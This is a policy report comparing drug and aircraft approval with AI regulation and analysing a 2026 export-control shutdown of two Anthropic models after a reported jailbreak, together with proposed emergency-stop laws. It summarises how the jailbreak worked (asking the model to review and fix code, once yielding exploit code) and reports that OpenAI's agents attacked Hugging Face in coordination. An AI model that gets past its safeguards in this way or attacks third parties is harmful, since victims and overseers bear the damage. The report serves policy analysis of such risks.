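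### How an aircraft design gets approval

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design and all its parts, and a production certificate, which lets it build copies. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on tests that would show the design is safe, and the manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses both certificates as possible models for AI.

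Engineers also classify each way the aircraft's systems could fail by how bad the result would be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets roughly these limits:

| Class of failure | Possible result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
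| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted faulty systems to cause at most one severe accident per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. Unlike the limit on rocket launches, the figure applies to each kind of failure separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate.

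Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both parts, such as a fire, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes. With very narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

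This arithmetic works less well for mistakes in complicated software. The FAA accepts in its guidance that testing every state of such a system may be impossible, so it relies partly on a disciplined development process. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, requires developers to document and trace their work throughout the software's life.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. It is separate from the FAA and can recommend changes but not order them. The FAA can then ground every aircraft of the same type or require repairs. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but a stricter review of the airliner's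 design would probably not have prevented the collision.

### What approval needs in order to work

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The tests and the power to refuse strengthen each other. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because a company cannot sell its drug without them, and it can refuse a drug on good grounds because it has the results.

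For this to work, officials must be able to identify the product and the firms that make it. They need to know which harms to look for and how to measure them. They also need to be able to tell whether firms ran the required tests and whether anyone is developing or selling a product without permission. In medicine, other institutions help. Doctors need licences, and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they consider useless.

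AI developers meet some of these conditions. Only a few firms build frontier models, and they train them in large data centres whose owners could notice an unreported run. However, Carpenter and Ezell identify two main obstacles. The first is enforcing the tests and the restrictions on development and release. The second, which they think is perhaps more important, is that catastrophic risk has no established indicators. Drug regulators have large samples and well-understood side effects, such as liver damage, whereas AI regulators have to anticipate events that have never happened. Banking regulators faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

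Weak regulation abroad could also undermine approval at home. Drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, because European regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards American standards rather than the reverse. But a dangerous model is more likely than a bad drug to harm people in countries that rejected it.

Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and better tests could gradually supply what is missing. They also acknowledge the main weakness of waiting, that society may struggle to recover from the worst AI disasters. Congress could learn from the 1937 poisonings because the country survived them easily.

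*Certified Safe* supports approval for AI but lists similar obstacles. Developers might secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, and nobody has a complete list of safety requirements or reliable experiments to check them. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how ready governments are to design an approval system around these obstacles. There has been some progress since 2024, especially in measuring hacking ability. But OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a regulator could miss a violation even if the developer was honest.

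### Seven assumptions behind product approval

Drug and aircraft approval relies on assumptions that even drugs and aircraft do not always meet. Frontier models also fail to meet them, and how badly depends largely on whether the developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers.

| Assumption | Weights kept by the developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The product is fixed | Fails partly | Fails wholly |
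| It has a defined use | Fails wholly | Fails wholly |
| Testers can measure the outcome | Fails for now | Fails for now |
| Failures are independent | Fails partly | Fails wholly |
| Regulators know who will use it | Fails partly | Fails wholly |
| The harm stays with the user | Fails wholly | Fails wholly |
| The release is reversible | Fails partly | Fails wholly |

A drug's active molecule is the same in every batch. One version of a model is equally fixed, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, safeguards and any further training. A regulator could approve a version together with its tools and safeguards, and review significant changes. Similarly, the FAA requires a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft design to at least check whether its safety assessment still holds. This approach would not work for models with published weights, which anyone can retrain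 without telling the regulator.

The FDA can compare a drug's benefits and side effects in people with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model isn't made for one particular use. The AI Now Institute concludes that drug-style approval suits specific AI products better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list everything people might do with a general model. That objection is decisive against certifying a model as safe and effective for every purpose. It is much weaker against a regulator that checks only whether the model would help someone cause one of a few listed catastrophes. Such a regulator would need to list dangers rather than uses, though it could miss a danger nobody had thought of.

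Clinical trials count deaths and illnesses directly, but even they miss rare ones. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. AI testers can't count catastrophes, so they measure dangerous abilities instead. Drug regulators also use substitutes, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs now win approval on such evidence. But researchers can later check whether the patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. AI researchers could make a similar check for hacking, because cyberattacks are common, but they may lack good evidence about pandemics for a long time.

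One patient's bad reaction to a medicine usually doesn't cause another's, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably work on the others. A million safe test conversations are therefore less reassuring than a million healthy patients. Copies can also act together, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A developer can add different kinds of safeguards, such as a separate filter and human monitoring, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. But attackers will look for a combination of failures that lets them through, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events that a manufacturer must consider, so the one-in-a-billion figure is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

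Drug companies can recruit trial patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, and airlines employ licensed pilots. AI developers cannot run safety tests with the criminals who might misuse their models, because criminals will not volunteer. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can at least check customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous abilities. Publishing the weights removes that check, because nobody knows who has a copy.

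Patients mostly bear the risks of their own medicines, and airline passengers choose to fly. There are exceptions, since overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and a crashing aircraft can kill people on the ground. But if an AI model helped to start a pandemic, almost none of the victims would have used the model. This strengthens the case for public approval, because the victims could not protect themselves by refusing the product. It also makes the FDA's method of weighing benefits against risks harder to copy, because the FDA mostly weighs them for the same group of patients, whereas an AI regulator would weigh benefits to some people against the risk of death for others.

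Recalling a physical product is slow. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, and more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can switch the model off in minutes, which makes it easier to control than a drug in this respect. But switching it off does not undo an attack or erase what users have learned. A drug that fails its trials can sit safely on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but someone may steal and use a model that its developer decided not to release.

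None of the seven assumptions holds for published weights, so a public body that approved their release could use almost none of the corrections that drug and aircraft regulators rely on after approval. It would need much stronger evidence before approving the release.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even when a product suits an approval system, the regulator may rely too heavily on the firm's judgment. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within two years of the model's first commercial flight, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

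American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw it. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. This classification allowed a weak design in which MCAS relied on one sensor. The rule against single failures would have prohibited that design if Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic.

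Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the problem in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

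The FAA then failed to use its power to ground the aircraft in time. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after China and many other countries had done so, and the ban lasted 20 months.

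Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Partly as a result, the FAA put more emphasis in its 2024 guidance on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond. It also told manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does not react as expected.

Like the FAA, AI regulators would be tempted to delegate because developers know the most about their own products. The closest equivalent to Boeing's classification is a developer's decision about whether its model has reached a dangerous level of ability, which determines the safeguards. Developers now make that decision under their own frameworks. The licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but developers would still choose and pay them.

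Delegation can work. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became extremely safe. Delegation is most dangerous when a product has new functions that regulators do not yet understand, and a new frontier model may have many. A public body could delegate routine tests but judge for itself how dangerous a model is, and reassess it whenever the developer makes it more capable. It could also demand the original test results and repeat some tests without warning. The UK's AI Security Institute has already found weaknesses in leading models, so a government can do at least part of this work. These precautions would make a failure like Boeing's less likely, though officials would still depend on the developer to reveal changes they had no reason to suspect.

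### What AI regulators could still copy

Requiring evidence before sale makes sense even if the evidence is imperfect. *Certified Safe* borrows a useful step from aircraft certification. Before the final tests, the regulator and the developer agree on the requirements and on an experiment for each one. The developer then can't run many tests and present only the ones its model passed.

Requiring approval also gives firms a reason to learn about their own products. The AI Now Institute argues that people understood little about how drugs worked until the FDA made companies investigate. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a firm would collect on its own, so the firm does more research. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies want a good reputation with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next drug. This incentive could be even stronger for AI developers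 because they release new models every few months. These benefits depend on the regulator asking for the right evidence, since a company will run an uninformative test if that is all it needs for approval.

A regulator could demand less of companies that help fund it. Drug companies pay fees that help the FDA hire enough reviewers. But the AI Now Institute warns that the agency must regularly account for its budget to the companies, which gives them leverage. A legislature could charge AI developers similar fees while setting the regulator's budget itself.

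Conditions on use would also transfer from medicines to AI. The FDA can limit a drug to patients with a prescription, and an AI regulator could limit access to a model's hacking abilities to vetted security researchers. Conditions that require work after approval are harder to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 required follow-up studies. An approval that expires unless the developer delivers the promised evidence would work better than a promise alone.

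Finally, regulators need to hear about harm that their tests missed. The FDA collects reports from doctors, insurers and companies, and searches health records for patterns that nobody reported. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but these reports depend on the developer noticing the problem. Legislators could create an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with a legal right to a developer's records after a serious incident. If the investigator were separate from the body that approves models, it would be freer to conclude that the approval had been a mistake.

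## Emergency powers to stop a model

A government that doesn't review models before release can still act on later reports of danger if it has the power to stop a model. Under this power, a model stays lawful until officials order otherwise. An emergency order can take effect within hours and affects only the model it names, whereas a licensing authority has to examine every model the law covers. But officials who issue an emergency order often know much less than a licensing authority would, because the developer has not had to prove anything to them beforehand and the warning may come from a competitor or a researcher with a single worrying example.

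The United States had no statute authorizing emergency orders to stop an AI model in June 2026, and it still has none. That month, the Commerce Department used an export law to stop two models.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask officials whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials.

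The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part in this plan, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find a danger. The order also relied on existing budgets.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A developer that cooperated therefore had no guarantee that the government would leave its model alone.

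### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

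The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the letter did not explicitly order a shutdown.

The letter took effect as quickly as an emergency order but, like a licence requirement, put the burden of proof on the company. Officials did not have to prove anything before the models went offline, and the models would stay off unless Anthropic persuaded officials to let it resume. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026),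 they also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later introduced bills that would create a statutory power to stop a model.

Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

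Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It had tested models with the government before, but the shutdown gave it a strong reason to offer more.

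### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

The government gave more than one reason for the letter. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models' abilities, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, officials mostly discussed the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

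Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the 111 the administration had approved for access to an earlier Mythos model. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If this account is right, the jailbreak may have affected when the government acted more than whether it did.

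Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said it had since given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that all eight could do it.

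This is strong evidence that the jailbreak Amazon reported added little danger, and anyone with access to the same report could repeat the test. It does not rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But that possibility already existed on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead, and it applies to every developer's models. The reported technique might have justified a short halt while somebody checked it, but it is hard to see how it justified a halt of eighteen days.

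Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision because the law did not require it, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. Transformer, however, had found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the government has not published its evaluation.

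### Whether using a model is an export

American export controls cover goods and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires.

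The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the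 letter applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canadians.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Fable 5 users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the weights stay where they are. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated this kind of remote software use as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

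The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Showing a foreigner a program's human-readable source code counts as a deemed export, but showing them the version that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

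Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. The weights are clearly technology, although a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might be needed to fix the problem. An answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might also count as technology, because it would be information needed to develop a controlled product. This seems to be the government's best argument. It supports blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

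Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, but the letter did not restrict Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified every customer's citizenship could have kept the same model online for Americans.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. It argued that no statute authorised the letter, and that officials need clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of this importance. The Supreme Court had relied on a similar principle in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after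 Legion sued, and Anthropic's customers regained access to the model without a court ruling on whether the government could do the same thing again.

### A request to OpenAI

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June and made the model generally available in July.

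The sources describe the government's role differently. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. If officials could reject a company, they were deciding who could use the model as well as when.

OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Because officials issued no order, they did not have to find that GPT-5.6 was dangerous or set an end date. OpenAI's main competitor had recently lost its two best models in one evening, so OpenAI had an example of what might happen if it refused.

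At the July hearing, Kessler made the threat fairly explicit. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. No developer has tested this by openly refusing. But a developer would be unwise to treat the review as optional when the official who controls export licences has said this to Congress.

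The framework was due by 1 August. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not released it publicly. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found flaws in American models before their release.

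### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace improvised orders with a fixed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce would begin by making a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which would not require a technical assessment at this stage. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to warn the developer and let it respond or fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would bind the developer as soon as the developer received it.

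The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. However, the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, would also judge the case. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days or 7 days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. The Secretary could not issue another on essentially the same facts.

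To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary would need a final order, with a written finding and the facts behind it. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding based on current facts each time. A developer could apply at any point to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to 10 years in prison.

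These rules would correct several faults of the June letter. An order would have to state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary could limit it to particular users or uses, for example by restricting Fable 5's answers about software flaws while leaving Mythos 5 with the organisations that were using it for defence. The order would also cover models the developer made by modifying the banned one, so the developer could not escape it by changing the name.

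The bill is much weaker on outside review. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. One federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether the Secretary was right. The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

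The bill makes this procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, including the President, may restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground in any other way would be illegal and unenforceable. But this protection depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A future Secretary could write a similar letter and argue that the exclusivity rule did not apply because the letter concerned diversion, not imminent catastrophe. The developer could answer that the diversion mattered only because of the catastrophe it might cause. Congress could settle the point by extending the rule to any restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities.

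### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, would require court review before an order to stop a model took effect, rather than afterward. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The judge would weigh the evidence afresh, with no duty to defer to the department, and the model would stay online if the evidence was unclear.

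A company that lost two models in an evening would understandably want this. The draft would also give the government much less power than Anthropic's chief executive seemed to offer in June. Rozenshtein quotes an essay, published days before the shutdown, in which Amodei said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment showed to present "unacceptable risks". Under that standard, the government could act long before a risk became imminent.

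The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected to the court requirement and to letting evaluators work without a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic then called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The critics of the court requirement have a good argument about speed but a weaker one about deference. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so a law could require a judge's approval without leaving a dangerous model online for weeks. The law would have to set a low standard of proof for that first order, because the department might have little more than Amazon's report in the first few hours.

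### The European Commission's recall power

The AI Act already lets the European Commission do what the Commerce Department did by letter, though more slowly. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

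Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so on 12 June that year it would have had to wait about seven weeks to act. The amendments that took effect that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law.

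### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

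This would deal with cases where a developer has lost control of a model and might be unable to obey an order to stop it. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off its models in hours because they ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled.

Descriptions of the bill differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware refers to a deployed model that "causes catastrophic harm", whereas *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, refers to systems that "could cause" it. As of 12 June, nobody had shown any harm from Fable 5, so the first wording would not have allowed an order, but the second might have.

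### 12 June under each procedure

Suppose that the same warning about Fable 5 arrived on the same Friday, and that each law was already in force.

| Procedure | Who acts first | Evidence needed | When the model stops | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export letter | Commerce | A risk that foreign military intelligence will get the model | Within five hours | Commerce, or a court if someone sues |
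| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | The same day | Commerce for up to 45 days, then a deferential court |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, by going to court | Enough to convince a judge of an imminent risk | When the judge rules | The court, or a higher one on appeal |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | An evaluation that raises serious concern | After the evaluation, and only in Europe | The Commission or the EU's courts |

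Under the FRONTIER Act, the shutdown could have lasted much longer. A provisional order served on 12 June could have run until 27 July. If Anthropic had requested a hearing immediately and the Secretary had taken the full 30 days, the decision would have come on 12 July. The Secretary could then have issued a final order by 19 July, and that order could have lasted until 17 October without renewal. No judge would have looked at the evidence for the first five weeks. The actual shutdown had faults, but it ended in less than half that time, and Legion was able to go to court on the eleventh day.

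Anthropic would have had better arguments, though, because it would have seen Amazon's report and could have shown the Secretary that eight other models did the same thing. The bill does not make clear how much this would have helped. It counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its separate exclusion for information that people can get elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. A Secretary could read this to mean that GPT-5.5's abilities did not excuse Fable 5's.

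Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have lost. It would have had to show a judge that a technique for finding software flaws threatened a catastrophe, while Anthropic demonstrated the same result on a small, cheap model. The procedure would have protected customers from a mistaken shutdown, but if the jailbreak had really unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities, the model would have stayed available to attackers during the court case.

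The European procedure would have been of little use that weekend, because an evaluation takes time and the law encourages discussion before a recall. It is much better suited to a developer that neglects a known danger for months. But a European recall would have been easier to carry out precisely, because a company can more easily estimate its users' locations than learn their nationalities.

### How long to stop a model on weak evidence

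Stopping a dangerous model too late can lead to irreversible harm, whereas officials can lift a mistaken order. This is a good reason to let them act on weak evidence at first, but a much weaker reason to let an order continue.

Suppose shutting down a model would cost users and the developer $100 million a day. A researcher reports a jailbreak, and officials think there is a 5% chance it is as serious as it looks. If it is, each day the model stays online carries a 1% chance of an attack that causes $300 billion of damage. The expected harm from leaving the model online is 0.05 × 0.01 × $300 billion, or $150 million a day, so a halt is worthwhile.

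Three days of testing then change the estimate. If the chance that the jailbreak is serious falls to 1%, the expected harm falls to $30 million a day and officials should lift the order, though the mistaken halt will have cost $300 million. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected harm is $1.5 billion a day and the model should stay off. But if nobody tests the claim, the estimate stays at 5% and the halt looks worthwhile indefinitely, even after eighteen days, when it has cost $1.8 billion. An emergency power should therefore require the government to test the claim quickly, and the order should lapse if it does not.

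*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a procedure for emergency orders. A statutory agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary, proportionate order. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have 30 days to give a written decision. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring, since the agency would reserve shutdowns for acute threats.

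Rasser argues that three days is enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from an earlier review. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so it has some of the necessary experience. The June case supports this argument, because comparing Fable 5 with other models did not require any new science. A claim about biological weapons would be harder to check, because verifying a model's answers may require laboratory work. Rasser's plan seems to leave the model online during the 72 hours. For the most serious claims, officials could have the power to stop the model first and use the three days to decide whether to keep it offline.

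A mistaken halt can itself be dangerous. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* quotes an open letter from security experts who said the controls had taken "the best models away from defenders". If a halt leaves hospitals or banks open to attack for longer, officials have to count that harm too. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, whom an American order may not reach.

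Officials would also need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Every current model has some weaknesses, and Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun to draft a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
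- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. The scale is a sensible starting point for a regulator, but companies should not set the score at which they must take their own models offline.

Even a fast and fair emergency power works only if somebody notices the danger in time, and OpenAI failed to notice it in time during the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, nobody Lutnick could have written to on the evening of 12 June would have been able to switch the model off.

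## The comparison with nuclear technology and dangerous pathogens

A government could control something that AI developers need, rather than wait to stop a finished model. The United States has done this with two other dangerous technologies. It has controlled nuclear technology partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, since nobody can build a reactor or a bomb without one of them. The federal government pays for much of the research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and has controlled it mainly through that funding.

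### From state monopoly to private reactors

The US government had nuclear technology before any company did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and did not allow private commercial use of the technology. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the Act as giving the government a virtual monopoly. The Cold War was beginning, and Congress wanted secrecy and more weapons.

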